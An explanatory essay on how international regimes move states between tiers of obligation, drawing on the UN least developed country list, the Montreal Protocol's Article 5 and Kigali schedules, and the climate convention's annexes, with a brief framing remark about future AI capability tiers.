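# Graduation rules: how international regimes move states between tiers of obligation, and what AI capability tiers would need

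## What a graduation rule is and what it has to settle

Many international agreements and organisations sort states into classes with different duties or benefits, usually because the states differ in wealth or in some capability. A graduation rule decides when a state moves from one class to another. The United Nations, for instance, keeps a list of least developed countries (LDCs), which are poor states with weak health and education or high exposure to shocks. They receive easier trade terms and extra aid. On 24 November 2026 Laos became the ninth country to leave the list, according to the World Trade Organization (WTO, 2026). Bangladesh was due to leave on the same day, but on 29 October the UN General Assembly gave it three more years. *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026), a bdnews24.com report, describes a voice vote in which no country objected.

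Bangladesh had passed the test on all three counts, each by a wider margin than Laos. The scores are in the UN Committee for Development Policy's latest three-yearly review, *The 2024 triennial review of the list of least developed countries* (2024). To pass on all three counts, a country needed an average income of at least $1,306 a person, at least 66 on an index of health and education, and no more than 32 on an index of vulnerability to economic and environmental shocks. Laos had an average income of $2,503 and scores of 74.8 and 29.8, while Bangladesh had an average income of $2,684 and scores of 77.5 and 21.9.

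Bangladesh and Nepal stood apart because both asked for more time. Outlook India's *UN Extends Bangladesh, Nepal LDC Graduation Deadline To 2029* reports their governments' argument that meeting the thresholds did not mean they were ready for the economic consequences of leaving the LDC category. That may well be right, but it also means that a state can meet the criteria for years without changing tier. Whoever writes a graduation rule therefore has to decide whether a state may make this argument, to whom, and how late.

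Treaties set different terms for different states because the same duty costs them very different amounts. A rich state may meet a new standard out of its existing budget, while a poor one would need years and outside money. A poor state can stay out of a treaty that imposes the full duty at once, so easier terms are a way to bring it in. Fairness is another argument for easier terms, and it is strongest where rich states caused most of the damage that a treaty is meant to repair. The argument from cost weakens as a state develops, and its competitors notice when it keeps terms written for a poorer country, so a regime with tiers eventually needs a way to move states between them. The question has become current again because any agreement that tied duties to AI capability would also need such a rule, and AI capability can change within months.

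### A common vocabulary

Regimes use different words for the same things. The UN places countries in a "category", while the climate convention lists them in "annexes". The terms in the table make the regimes comparable.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | A class of parties that share the same obligations or benefits under a regime | The UN's least developed countries |
| Graduation | A party's move to a tier with heavier obligations or fewer benefits because it has developed or gained capability | Laos leaving the LDC list |
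| Reverse graduation | A party's return to a tier it had left | Indonesia borrowing again from the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries after the Asian financial crisis |
| Criterion | What a regime measures | Income per person |
| Threshold | The value at which the tier changes | $1,306 a person in the UN's 2024 review |
| Trigger | The event that starts a reclassification, such as a measured value, a vote, a request or a date | A second consecutive pass in the UN's reviews |
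| Automatic graduation | Reclassification that follows from meeting the criteria, with no further decision by the party concerned or by other parties | A trade preference that ends by law once a country's income has stayed above a set line for a set number of years |
| Self-declaration | A rule under which each party states its own tier | A WTO member calling itself a developing country |
| Smooth transition | A period in which benefits are phased out, or duties phased in, around graduation | The three years that former LDCs have to adjust to WTO rules |
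| Hysteresis | A gap between the threshold for leaving a tier and the threshold for re-entering it, which stops parties near the line from switching back and forth | An LDC income line of $1,018 for entry and $1,222 for exit in 2021 |
| GNI per capita | Gross national income, which is what a country's residents earn at home and abroad in a year, divided by population | $2,503 for Laos, averaged over 2020–2022 |

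Graduation always happens within one regime, so a state can be too rich for one kind of support and still qualify for another. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *Handbook on the Least Developed Country Category* (2024) lists income thresholds of $1,315 a person for the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, $1,810 for Gavi, which pays for vaccines, and $13,845 for development aid in general. Bangladesh's income per person is well above the Gavi threshold but a fifth of the one for general aid. Of the 45 countries on the least developed country (LDC) list in April 2024, the World Bank classed 20 as lower-middle-income and one as upper-middle-income.

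### Seven questions

The drafters of a graduation rule have to settle seven things: what to measure, who measures it, whether the threshold is fixed or moves, how often anyone checks, who decides, what happens in between, and whether a state can return to an earlier tier. Anything they leave open will be settled in practice. If they don't specify who decides, states tend to stay in their current tier because nobody has the authority to move them.

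Income per person is the usual criterion, mainly because a figure exists for nearly every state, but it can mislead. Tuvalu's income per person in the 2024 review was $6,830, more than five times the threshold, yet its vulnerability score was 50.8, well above the maximum of 32 for passing. The UN committee therefore uses three criteria and requires a country to meet any two, although a country with three times the threshold income can qualify on income alone. Using more criteria describes a country better but leaves more to argue about. Other regimes measure the regulated activity directly. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, uses the kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals consumed per person.

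The state itself, a secretariat, independent experts or the other parties can do the measuring. For the LDC list, the UN Committee for Development Policy does it, and its 24 members serve in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their governments. However, much of the raw data still originates in national statistical offices. When the committee considered Myanmar in 2024, it found that international sources disagreed about the country's income. Under self-declaration, there is no measurement, and each state judges its own case.

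A threshold set in money has to be adjusted, because inflation would eventually carry every country over a fixed one. The UN Committee for Development Policy (2023) ties its income threshold to the line below which the World Bank calls a country low-income. The exit threshold was $1,222 in the 2021 review, according to a country profile by UN DESA (2021), the UN's economic and social department, and $1,306 three years later. Nepal, with $1,300, would have cleared the older threshold by $78 but missed the newer one by $6, though it qualified anyway on the other two criteria. A threshold set in a physical quantity can stay fixed, as the Montreal Protocol's does at 0.3 kilograms a person. The UN's method avoids negotiating the number at each review, whereas parties that must agree on every adjustment can bargain over the threshold itself.

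How often to check depends on how fast the criterion changes and how noisy it is. The UN committee reviews the list every three years and requires a country to pass two consecutive reviews. A standard preparatory period adds another three years, so even an exit without delays takes about six years. The second review is worthwhile because a country's results may not last. Zambia met the criteria in 2021, but by 2024 its income had fallen and it met only one of the three. A rule that required only one pass would have started its exit after the 2021 review. The drawback is that the data are old. The 2024 review used incomes from 2020 to 2022, though a lag of that length does little harm for a quantity that grows by a few per cent a year.

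The power to decide is where regimes differ most. On the LDC list the committee recommends, the UN's Economic and Social Council endorses, and the General Assembly takes note and sets the date. The committee's handbook is explicit that recommendations "do not follow automatically" from the scores. A government must agree before its country joins the list, while its consent is not needed for the country to leave, though the committee hears its views. Each stage is a point at which a country can stay put:

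- Myanmar passed all three criteria in 2024, and the committee deferred its decision because the data did not yet show the damage done by the military takeover of 2021.
- The committee recommended Tuvalu in 2012 and Kiribati in 2018, and the Council has repeatedly put off considering either.
- For Bangladesh the committee thought an extension shorter than three years would serve the country better, as The Financial Express reported in *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026). The Assembly granted the full three.

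Myanmar's case supports discretion, since an automatic rule would have acted on numbers that everyone involved had reason to distrust. Tuvalu and Kiribati support an automatic rule. The committee accepts that both remain extremely vulnerable and says they need support for that reason whether or not they are LDCs. It also warns that keeping countries on the list long after they have stopped resembling the rest of the group damages the category's credibility. The choice between automatic and discretionary graduation therefore depends partly on whether it is worse to risk graduating a country on unreliable data or keeping one on the list too long.

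A state that loses every benefit on a single day has a strong reason to contest the date. A smooth transition weakens that reason by giving the state time to prepare and continuing some benefits after exit. Countries leaving the LDC list normally get three years to prepare. In 2021 the General Assembly gave Bangladesh, Laos and Nepal five, which the UN's *Graduation of Bangladesh, Lao People’s Democratic Republic and Nepal* attributes to the need to recover from COVID-19. But a state can also use the preparatory period to ask for more time, and Bangladesh's extension came in the last month of a period that was already longer than usual.

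Last, a graduation rule has to settle how a country can return to its old tier. If entry and exit used the same income threshold, a country whose income hovered around it could change tier at every review, and neither its government nor its trading partners could plan. The UN rule guards against this by setting different tests for entry and exit. In 2021 the income threshold for exit was a fifth higher than the one for entry. A country also has to meet all three criteria to join but only has to clear two to leave, and entry takes one review while exit takes two. A former LDC that became poor enough could in principle rejoin, though none of the nine has. A route back makes leaving less risky, which ought to reduce resistance to it, but if returning is too easy, graduation does little to settle a country's status.

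### Upper tiers that states avoid and upper tiers that they seek

All of this assumes that moving up leaves a state worse off in some way. In most tiered regimes it does, because the state takes on duties or loses benefits, and so has an interest in delay. Ajker Patrika's *Bangladesh secures three-year LDC graduation deferment* reports that 73 per cent of Bangladesh's exports use LDC preferences and would otherwise face an average tariff of 12.5 per cent. A government with that much to lose has good reason to question the data, stress its weaknesses and ask for time.

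Pride works against this, sometimes strongly. Laos's ambassador to the WTO called his country's exit a "historic milestone". In 2024, Cambodia, Djibouti and Senegal all professed a strong commitment to graduating while asking for five years to prepare. Zimbabwe met the conditions for joining the list in five reviews between 2006 and 2018 and objected every time, and Ghana and Papua New Guinea have also declined to join. These governments turned down benefits, presumably to avoid the label. Still, states resist a burdensome tier mostly by arguing about the date, which a graduation rule is supposed to set.

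In a few regimes the upper tier is a privilege. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and bars every other party from having them. Joining that tier would not count as graduation in the sense above, because the state would shed an obligation by gaining a capability, but the drafters still had to decide where to draw the line. They defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so no other state can qualify now, however many weapons it builds.

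The two kinds of tier call for opposite precautions. If the upper tier is a burden, states have reason to understate what they can do, and automatic graduation helps because they cannot postpone it. States have reason to display what they can do when the upper tier is a privilege, so an automatic rule would reward the step that the treaty exists to prevent. Some arrangements combine burdens and privileges. At the International Monetary Fund, a member's quota sets both how much it pays in and how many votes it has, and fast-growing economies have pressed for larger quotas even though they would have to pay in more.

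## The Montreal Protocol and its per-person consumption threshold

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which states phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The first chemicals it covered were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and halons, used to put out fires. Its 198 parties fall into two tiers. Developing countries get more time, along with money from the other parties for the transition. Article 5 sets out the easier terms, so diplomats call the countries that have them Article 5 parties.

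### The test in Article 5

The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, publishes the text as *Article 5*, along with the decisions in which the parties have interpreted it. Under paragraph 1, a party may use the easier terms if:

- it is a developing country;
- it consumes less than 0.3 kilograms a person each year of the chemicals in Annex A, which are five CFCs and the halons;
- it is below that level on the day the treaty enters into force for it, or at any time afterwards until 1 January 1999.

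A party that qualifies may delay its compliance with the controls for ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs". The drafters evidently intended the delay for domestic uses such as refrigeration, not for an export industry.

Consumption here means production plus imports minus exports, as defined in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). Officials also weight each chemical by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11. The weight is 1.0 for CFC-12 and 0.8 for CFC-113, according to the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's 2024 edition of the *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, a later change to the treaty.

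A hypothetical developing country of 20 million people makes 3,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in one year, imports 2,500 and exports 500, which leaves 5,000. It also imports 1,000 tonnes of CFC-113, which count as 800. Its consumption is 5,800 tonnes, or 0.29 kilograms per person, so it qualifies. If consumption rises to 6,500 tonnes, the figure becomes 0.325 and the country is over the limit. But if its population has also grown to 22 million, the figure is 0.295 and it still qualifies.

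Paragraph 2 of Article 5 also bars Article 5 parties from exceeding the same 0.3 kilograms per person in any year. Paragraph 3 uses it to cap the baseline, the quantity from which a country's later cuts are measured. For Annex A chemicals, the baseline is average consumption in 1995–1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever is lower. If the invented country had averaged 6,500 tonnes in those years with 20 million people, its baseline would have been 6,000 tonnes.

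In 1992 the parties brought the developed countries' deadline for ending CFC consumption forward to 1 January 1996. But after a review of developing countries' situation, due by 1995, they counted developing countries' ten-year delay from the older schedule agreed in London in 1990, which ended CFC consumption in 2000. Developing countries therefore had until 2010, fourteen years after developed countries.

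A country's tier also determines who pays for its compliance. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) recounts that the parties set up the Multilateral Fund at their London meeting to cover the extra costs of compliance for Article 5 parties, and that they replenish it every three years. Article 5 makes developing countries' compliance depend on this funding. A country that cannot meet its obligations because support has fallen short may notify the Secretariat, and the other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the matter. A country that loses Article 5 status therefore loses both its extra time to comply and its funding, and may also be asked to contribute to the Fund.

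### A list joined to a measurement

The treaty does not define "developing country". Instead, at their first meeting, in May 1989, the parties adopted a list of about 130 states, which the environmental law database ECOLEX reproduces in *Decision I/12E* (1989). Bangladesh and Chad were on it, but so were Kuwait, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Turkey, South Africa and the Soviet Union were not. To use the easier terms, a state needed a place on the list, which was decided politically, and a calculated consumption below 0.3 kilograms a person. The consumption limit mattered most for the rich states on the list, because few poor ones used enough of the chemicals to come near it.

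Turkey asked to join the list in 1991. The parties agreed, noting that the World Bank, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) all classed it as developing. They also asked a working group to define criteria for future applicants, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Proposal by South Africa to be classified as a Party* (1997). The group recommended having no criteria at all. The parties noted that advice in *Decision IV/7* of 1992, and from then on they considered each application individually. This made it easy to let a deserving country in, but it also meant that no level of income would remove a country from the list.

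### Parties over the limit and parties without data

Three decisions settled questions that Article 5 had left open. The first, *Decision IV/15* of 1992, dealt with countries that exceeded 0.3 kilograms when they were already Article 5 parties. The parties agreed to consider such cases one by one, "when requested to do so by the developing country". The committee that handles non-compliance would look for an amicable solution, such as a schedule of reductions or technical and financial help. For a country already in the tier, exceeding the threshold thus became a compliance problem and did not lead to graduation.

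The parties were stricter with countries that had not yet qualified. In *Decision V/4* of 1993 they noted that six countries on the 1989 list (Cyprus, Kuwait, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) were outside Article 5 because each consumed more than 0.3 kilograms a person. This is the clearest case in the treaty's history of a number deciding a state's tier, although it was closer to a failure to qualify than to graduation. The same decision readmitted Malta and Bahrain, with effect from 1991, because their data put them below the limit. The parties said they would revise the status of the six if new data warranted it, and all six later came under Article 5.

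The third decision, *Decision VI/5* of 1994, dealt with missing data and the terms of return. When a developing country had not reported complete figures, the Secretariat could classify it temporarily for two years, with up to two more if the country had asked the treaty's committees for help. A country could also lose this status by failing to report base-year data within a year after the Fund's executive committee approved its national programme, so the consequences of not reporting at least fell on the country responsible. In 2003 the parties noted in *Decision XV/17* that Cambodia, Nauru, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Suriname had reported, so they no longer needed the temporary label, while others still had not reported.

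Countries supplied their own figures, which left room for false reporting. As its one safeguard against convenient corrections, the 1994 decision let a party correct its data for a past year but kept its classification for that year unchanged.

A country that returned to Article 5 status received only what remained of the ten-year grace period. The parties would not ask it to contribute to the Fund, but they urged it not to request money for its national programme. They made an exception for countries that had been excluded only because their first classification was based on incomplete data and proved wrong. For the rest, the decision created something close to a middle tier, with the developing countries' timetable but not their funding. This was sensible for Singapore or Kuwait, which needed time to replace equipment but could afford it.

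### Who moved, and at whose request

The Secretariat's index of these decisions, *Definitions and classification*, lists twelve from between 1996 and 2013 on the status of individual countries. Seven concern countries that wanted Article 5 status, and five concern countries that wanted to give it up. In every case the country itself had applied.

Georgia was missing from the list because it had been part of the Soviet Union in 1989. The Ozone Secretariat's *Proposal by Georgia to be classified as a Party* (1996) records its government's argument that Georgia produced none of the chemicals, had never consumed more than 0.3 kilograms per person and had a national product of only $560 per person. In an addendum, the Secretariat told delegates that the World Bank's income threshold for developing countries was $5,295 per person. The parties had declined to write their own definition of a developing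 country and used other organisations' definitions case by case. They accepted Georgia in *Decision VIII/29* and Moldova a year later in *Decision IX/26*, citing the World Bank, the OECD and UNDP both times.

In 1997 South Africa applied for a reverse graduation, asking to be reclassified as a developing country. Its case was harder because it had been complying on the developed countries' schedule since joining in 1990. It was an upper-middle-income country, but its consumption had been below 0.3 kilograms per person when it joined, and other environmental treaties treated it as developing. The parties agreed in *Decision IX/27*, after South Africa promised not to go back to chemicals it had already phased out and not to ask the Multilateral Fund to pay for commitments that developed countries had made before that meeting.

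The second promise had limits because it was tied to past commitments, and such a promise loses force whenever a treaty adds new ones. By 2003 South Africa wanted help with methyl bromide, a fumigant that the parties had brought under control for developing countries in the year South Africa was reclassified. *Decision XV/49* records that it had to apply instead to the Global Environment Facility, a separate environmental fund. In 2007 the parties tightened the controls on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the first generation of replacements for CFCs. They held in *Decision XIX/7* that these were new obligations for all developing countries, and that South Africa could therefore receive Fund assistance.

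Armenia's condition was simpler. When the parties admitted it in 2002 (*Decision XIV/2*), they required it to finish ratifying the 1990 London Amendment before it could receive anything from the Fund.

Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus, Romania and Croatia are the five countries that have left Article 5 status, none simply because it became rich. Malta's per-person consumption had been both above and below the threshold before it asked to leave in 2004. The parties approved the request in *Decision XVI/40* and noted that Malta would assume the obligations of the upper tier. Cyprus followed a year later in *Decision XVII/2*, with full obligations from 2005. The parties gave no reasons in either decision, but all five countries joined the European Union between 2004 and 2013, and EU law already imposed stricter ozone controls than Article 5 did. Joining the EU had therefore probably removed most of the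 benefit of keeping Article 5 status.

### After the test lapsed

After 1 January 1999 a party could no longer qualify by reducing its consumption, although a state that joined the treaty later still faced the test on its own date of entry. The parties did not replace the test, and Singapore and Qatar are still classed as developing countries under the Protocol. The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person remained, but it applied to CFCs and halons, and once developing countries had stopped using those, every country was below it. The drafters had chosen a criterion that would stop distinguishing between countries if the treaty succeeded.

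This has done less harm than one might expect, because Article 5 grants a delay, not a permanent exemption. When the delay for a chemical runs out, an Article 5 party has much the same duty as everyone else, and no one has to decide that it has graduated. The difficulty returns whenever the parties add a new family of chemicals, because they must again decide who gets extra time.

They faced that question in 2016 with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced HCFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, though they do not damage the ozone layer. Under the Kigali Amendment, in force since 2019, countries reduce them in steps from a baseline measured in carbon dioxide equivalents. The baseline combines a country's average HFC consumption over three years with a share of its earlier HCFC baseline.

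| | Main schedule for developed countries | Article 5, Group 1 | Article 5, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years for average HFC consumption | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| First limit, as a share of baseline | 90% in 2019–2023 | 100% in 2024–2028 | 100% in 2028–2031 |
| Second limit | 60% in 2024–2028 | 90% in 2029–2034 | 90% in 2032–2036 |
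| Third limit | 30% in 2029–2033 | 70% in 2035–2039 | 80% in 2037–2041 |
| Fourth limit | 20% in 2034–2035 | 50% in 2040–2044 | 70% in 2042–2046 |
| Final limit | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

Most developing countries, including China, are in Group 1. Group 2 consists of Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. No threshold separates the groups, and income doesn't explain the split, since Group 2 includes both Pakistan and Qatar. Many Group 2 members have very hot climates and depend heavily on air conditioning, but they got the later dates by negotiating for them. The later baseline years also help these countries, because a country with fast-growing demand can count more of that growth in its baseline.

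Five former Soviet republics in the upper tier, including Russia, also obtained a slower start, with limits of 95 per cent in 2020–2024 and 65 per cent in 2025–2028 before they rejoin the main schedule. The parties thus dealt with differences within each tier by splitting its timetable, without moving any state to another tier. They probably could not have reached agreement otherwise, because graduating Saudi Arabia or Singapore would in practice have required those states' consent, whereas a choice of dates offered every government terms it could accept.

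### Changing the schedule without ratification

Article 2(9) lets the parties tighten controls on chemicals already in the treaty through a procedure called adjustment. It starts from the regular scientific and technical assessments. The Secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it, and the parties try to agree by consensus. If they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the Article 5 parties voting and a majority of the others. Six months after formal notice, the adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it. Under the original 1987 rule, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest users more weight.

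An amendment, by contrast, binds only the states that ratify it. According to the 1993 handbook, only 65 parties had ratified the London Amendment of June 1990 by the end of July 1993, whereas the adjustments agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992 bound all parties by 22 September 1993. The Kigali Amendment had 173 ratifications by July 2026, almost ten years after its adoption.

Adjustments have changed developing countries' duties a great deal. The 2007 adjustment moved their final phase-out date for HCFCs from 2040 to 2030, apart from a small allowance, mostly for servicing old equipment. But Article 2(9) lets the parties adjust only the weight given to each chemical and the scope, amount and timing of the cuts, not the definition of an Article 5 party. The University of Oregon's text of *Adjustments agreed at the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* (1997), for instance, shows that the parties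 added production baselines to paragraph 3 of Article 5 but left paragraph 1, which contains the definition, unchanged.

The parties would need an amendment to write a new test into paragraph 1, and the countries likely to fail the test could decline to ratify it. The voting rule is also an obstacle because each tier can block an adjustment. Moving countries between tiers would therefore change the balance between the blocs, which gives developing countries as a group a reason to protect even their richest members. I think this is the main limit of the Montreal model.

 

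### Who should still receive money

The fixed membership of Article 5 costs other governments money through the Fund. In 2023 the parties agreed a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The next replenishment, for 2027–2029, was a main item when they met in Kigali in November 2026. In May the treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at $1.282 billion to $1.755 billion, and it later lowered the range to $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The parties were still negotiating the sum when ministers spoke on 5 November, according to KT Press' *Rwanda PM* (2026).

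Donors mostly objected to the size of the estimate. At the preparatory meeting in July, Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States wanted the panel to use countries' actual consumption rather than the maximum the treaty allows. Australia and the United States said that the previous replenishment had far exceeded what developing countries needed. The United States had made the same complaint in November 2025, when it predicted that the Fund's executive committee would approve little more than half of the money, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Indonesia, Türkiye, China and Lebanon replied that needs were growing and the replenishment should match them.

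Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of that opening debate includes no proposal to take any country out of Article 5. Countries argued instead about how to divide funding within the tier. Cuba, Samoa and the Cook Islands wanted more for countries that use very little of the chemicals, because training and administration cost them almost as much as they cost larger users. China questioned grouping countries by consumption and opposed using a selective method for individual countries. Its objection is understandable, since a formula that gives small consumers more could later give large ones less. Some sorting by ability to pay already happens at the company level, because the panel deducts 15 per cent from its manufacturing estimate to allow for foreign-owned factories.

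At the July meeting, only Azerbaijan, an upper-tier country that had just ratified the Kigali Amendment, made a request concerning a country's timetable. It asked for an agenda item on the paragraphs that contain the slower schedule for some developed countries, presumably because it hoped to use that schedule itself.

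## The climate convention's country lists and why they rarely change

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change is the 1992 treaty under which states later made the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Its negotiators sorted states by listing them by name in two annexes, and they gave no reason for any listing. They did not adopt a per-person threshold like the Montreal Protocol's, though they mentioned that treaty in the preamble.

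States in Annex I committed to limiting their greenhouse gas emissions, with the aim of returning them to 1990 levels by 2000, and to reporting on their progress in more detail than other parties. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then set numerical targets for them. States in Annex II, all of which are also in Annex I, must also pay the full agreed cost of developing countries' reports and the extra cost of agreed climate measures, finance the transfer of technology, and help the most vulnerable countries adapt (United Nations, 1992, Article 4). Every other party has only general duties, and under Article 4(7) even those depend on whether the developed countries deliver the money and technology.

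### Names without a criterion

Article 1 of the convention defines nine terms, but "developed country" is not among them. The negotiators instead built the lists from two existing groups of countries. Annex II consisted of the European Economic Community and the 24 states that then belonged to the OECD, whose members were mostly rich market economies. Annex I included all of these plus eleven states of the former Eastern bloc. The convention allows the eleven some flexibility in meeting their commitments because they were moving to a market economy, and it does not require them to fund other countries.

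Both annexes fitted the politics of 1992 better than any measure of wealth or pollution. Turkey was in both because it belonged to the OECD. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and the three Baltic states were in Annex I, but Kazakhstan and the other former Soviet republics were in neither. When Mexico, South Korea, Chile and Israel later joined the OECD, their position under the convention did not change, because the negotiators had copied the OECD's membership as it stood without making membership a criterion.

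### The amendment route

Article 4(2)(f) required the parties to review the lists by 31 December 1998 and to make any appropriate changes "with the approval of the Party concerned". The parties therefore could not use the review to graduate a state that objected. The article set no date for a second review.

Articles 15 and 16 set out the general procedure. Any party may propose a change to an annex, and the secretariat must circulate the text at least six months before the conference that will consider it. The parties try to reach consensus, and if they fail they may adopt the change by a three-quarters majority of those present and voting. It takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies the parties, except for any party that rejects it in writing. A state placed in Annex I against its will could therefore refuse. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, an adjustment binds even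 the states that voted against it.

A state can also volunteer for the emissions commitments of Annex I without changing the lists. Under Article 4(2)(g), it notifies the UN that it intends to be bound by them, and nobody else has to agree.

The parties have changed the lists four times, according to the United Nations edition that records the amendments:

| Change | Conference that adopted it | In force |
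|---|---|---|
| Croatia, the Czech Republic, Liechtenstein, Monaco, Slovakia and Slovenia join Annex I | 1997 | 13 August 1998 |
| Turkey leaves Annex II | 2001 | 28 June 2002 |
| Malta joins Annex I | 2009 | 26 October 2010 |
| Cyprus joins Annex I | 2011 | 9 January 2013 |

The first change was partly a correction, since the Czech Republic and Slovakia replaced Czechoslovakia, which had been on the original list. Malta and Cyprus probably moved because they had joined the European Union, which was also why they moved under the Montreal Protocol. None of the eight states entered Annex II, so none took on the duty to pay. The number of states with that duty has fallen from 24 to 23 and has never risen.

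### Turkey and Kazakhstan

Turkey objected to its listing in both annexes from the start and stayed out of the convention for more than a decade. In 1997 Azerbaijan and Pakistan proposed deleting it from both, presumably because only a party may propose an amendment and Turkey was not yet one. The parties discussed the matter in the 1998 review and at the next two conferences but did not settle it. Turkey then asked only to leave Annex II. The parties agreed in November 2001, and their decision, UNFCCC's *Amendment to the list in Annex II to the Convention* (2001), also invited parties to recognise Turkey's "special circumstances" within Annex I. Turkey joined the convention in 2004.

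The phrase did not give Turkey access to the support developing countries receive, and in April 2021 it asked to leave Annex I as well. Its position paper, reproduced in UNFCCC's *Proposal from Turkey to amend the list of Parties* (2021), makes a good case against the list. In 1992 Turkey emitted 3.88 tonnes of greenhouse gases per person, the lowest in Annex I, where the average was 14.37. Half of the world's ten largest emitters were outside the annex. The World Bank, the OECD and the Montreal Protocol all treated Turkey as a developing country.

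Turkey also wrote that it wanted better access to climate finance, though not to the funds reserved for the poorest and most vulnerable. This probably made agreement harder. Developing countries had little reason to welcome another large claimant, and developed countries had little reason to let a country leave the group with emissions commitments. The parties had confirmed Turkey's special circumstances in 2010, 2011, 2012 and 2014, which they could do without giving anything up, but they did not grant the 2021 request, so Turkey is still in Annex I.

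Kazakhstan wanted to move the other way. On 24 April 1999 it proposed adding itself to Annex I, and in March 2000 it gave notice under Article 4(2)(g). UNFCCC's *Amendment proposed by Kazakhstan to add its name to the list* (2001) records the terms on which the parties settled the matter at that year's conference. Once Kazakhstan ratified the Kyoto Protocol, it would count as an Annex I party under the protocol but remain outside Annex I under the convention, so it could volunteer for the duties without changing its convention status.

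Kyoto status was of little use without a target in Annex B, the protocol's own list. Kazakhstan's ratification took effect on 17 September 2009, and the next day it proposed a target of 100 per cent of its 1992 emissions for 2008–2012. The parties postponed the question from one conference to the next. UNFCCC's *Proposal from Kazakhstan to amend Annex B to the Kyoto Protocol* (2012) shows that it was still on their agenda in late 2012, when that period was almost over. That year the parties included Kazakhstan in a new round of targets for 2013–2020, but the amendment containing them entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period.

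The other parties had one substantive reason for caution. Emissions fell steeply across the former Soviet Union in the 1990s, so a target set at the 1992 level might have required no effort and left Kazakhstan with surplus allowances to sell. Kazakhstan offered to be flexible about the base year and the target. The parties could have negotiated those terms within a year or two, so the delay of more than a decade suggests that the procedure was also at fault.

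### Who is on the lists now

The table shows approximate figures for 2023. Emissions are carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, and income is GNI per capita.

| State | Annexes | Tonnes of CO₂ per person | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | None | 40 | $70,000 |
| Singapore | None | 9 | $70,000 |
| South Korea | None | 11 | $35,000 |
| China | None | 8 | $13,000 |
| United States | I and II | 14 | $80,000 |
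| Portugal | I and II | 4 | $26,000 |
| Romania | I | 4 | $17,000 |
| Turkey | I | 5 | $12,000 |
| Ukraine | I | 4 | $5,000 |

Portugal has a treaty obligation to help pay for climate measures in developing countries, while Singapore, with well over twice Portugal's income per person, has none. Ukraine has heavier duties than Qatar, although its people earn about a fourteenth as much and emit about a tenth as much. The emissions comparison is a little unfair to Qatar, because its total includes emissions from processing gas that other countries burn. Even so, no plausible rule based on income and emissions would put Ukraine in the upper tier and Qatar in the lower one.

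### Formulas that the parties did not adopt

During the 2000s, researchers designed replacements for the lists, for use after Kyoto's first targets ended in 2012. In a multistage scheme, countries climb a ladder. On the lowest step they have no numerical target. On the next they limit the growth of their emissions, for example by cutting emissions per unit of economic output, and on the highest they make absolute cuts. Michel den Elzen and colleagues in the Netherlands worked out a version in which the step depends on a capability–responsibility index:

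index = income per person (in thousands of euros, adjusted for purchasing power) + emissions per person (in tonnes of CO₂ equivalent)

Suppose the second step begins at 5 and the third at 12. A country with an income of €6,000 a person and emissions of 4 tonnes scores 10, so it has to limit the growth of its emissions. Ten years later its income is €9,000 and its emissions are 3.5 tonnes. It now scores 12.5 and has to make absolute cuts, even though its emissions have fallen. That is defensible if the purpose is to ask more of richer countries, but a government that had just cut emissions would find the stricter requirement hard to explain at home.

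The formula also implicitly treats a thousand euros of income as equal to a tonne of emissions, though nothing in climate science supports that equivalence. If the designers had counted income in hundreds of euros, it would have far outweighed emissions.

Axel Michaelowa, Sonja Butzengeiger and Martina Jung proposed "graduation and deepening" in 2005. They too used income and emissions per person to decide which developing countries should take on targets, and they combined this with deeper cuts by countries that already had targets. This addresses the common complaint that rich states ask others to graduate instead of doing more themselves.

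The way an index combines income and emissions can decide the outcome. An index could, for example, divide a country's figures by the averages of the states already bound and take the mean of the two ratios. If those averages were €25,000 and 12 tonnes, the invented country would score 0.36 on income and 0.29 on emissions, or about 0.33 overall. With a threshold of one half, it would have no target, whereas under the additive index it must make absolute cuts. Governments can do these calculations before they negotiate, so each would know which formula to oppose.

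The parties adopted neither scheme. Ghosh and Woods (2009) observed that the convention had no timetable for binding commitments by developing countries and no agreed procedure for graduating them. To introduce such a procedure, the parties would have needed the agreement of the countries it was meant to move.

### Why even willing states have trouble moving

Depledge's *The road less travelled* (2009) studied states that wanted to change annex. The regime lets parties move voluntarily in principle, but she found their experience had been mixed, partly because the procedures were onerous and the politics contentious. She recommended making Kyoto's Annex B easier to amend, despite the environmental concerns, so that the regime could take in new participants and narrow the gap between the two groups.

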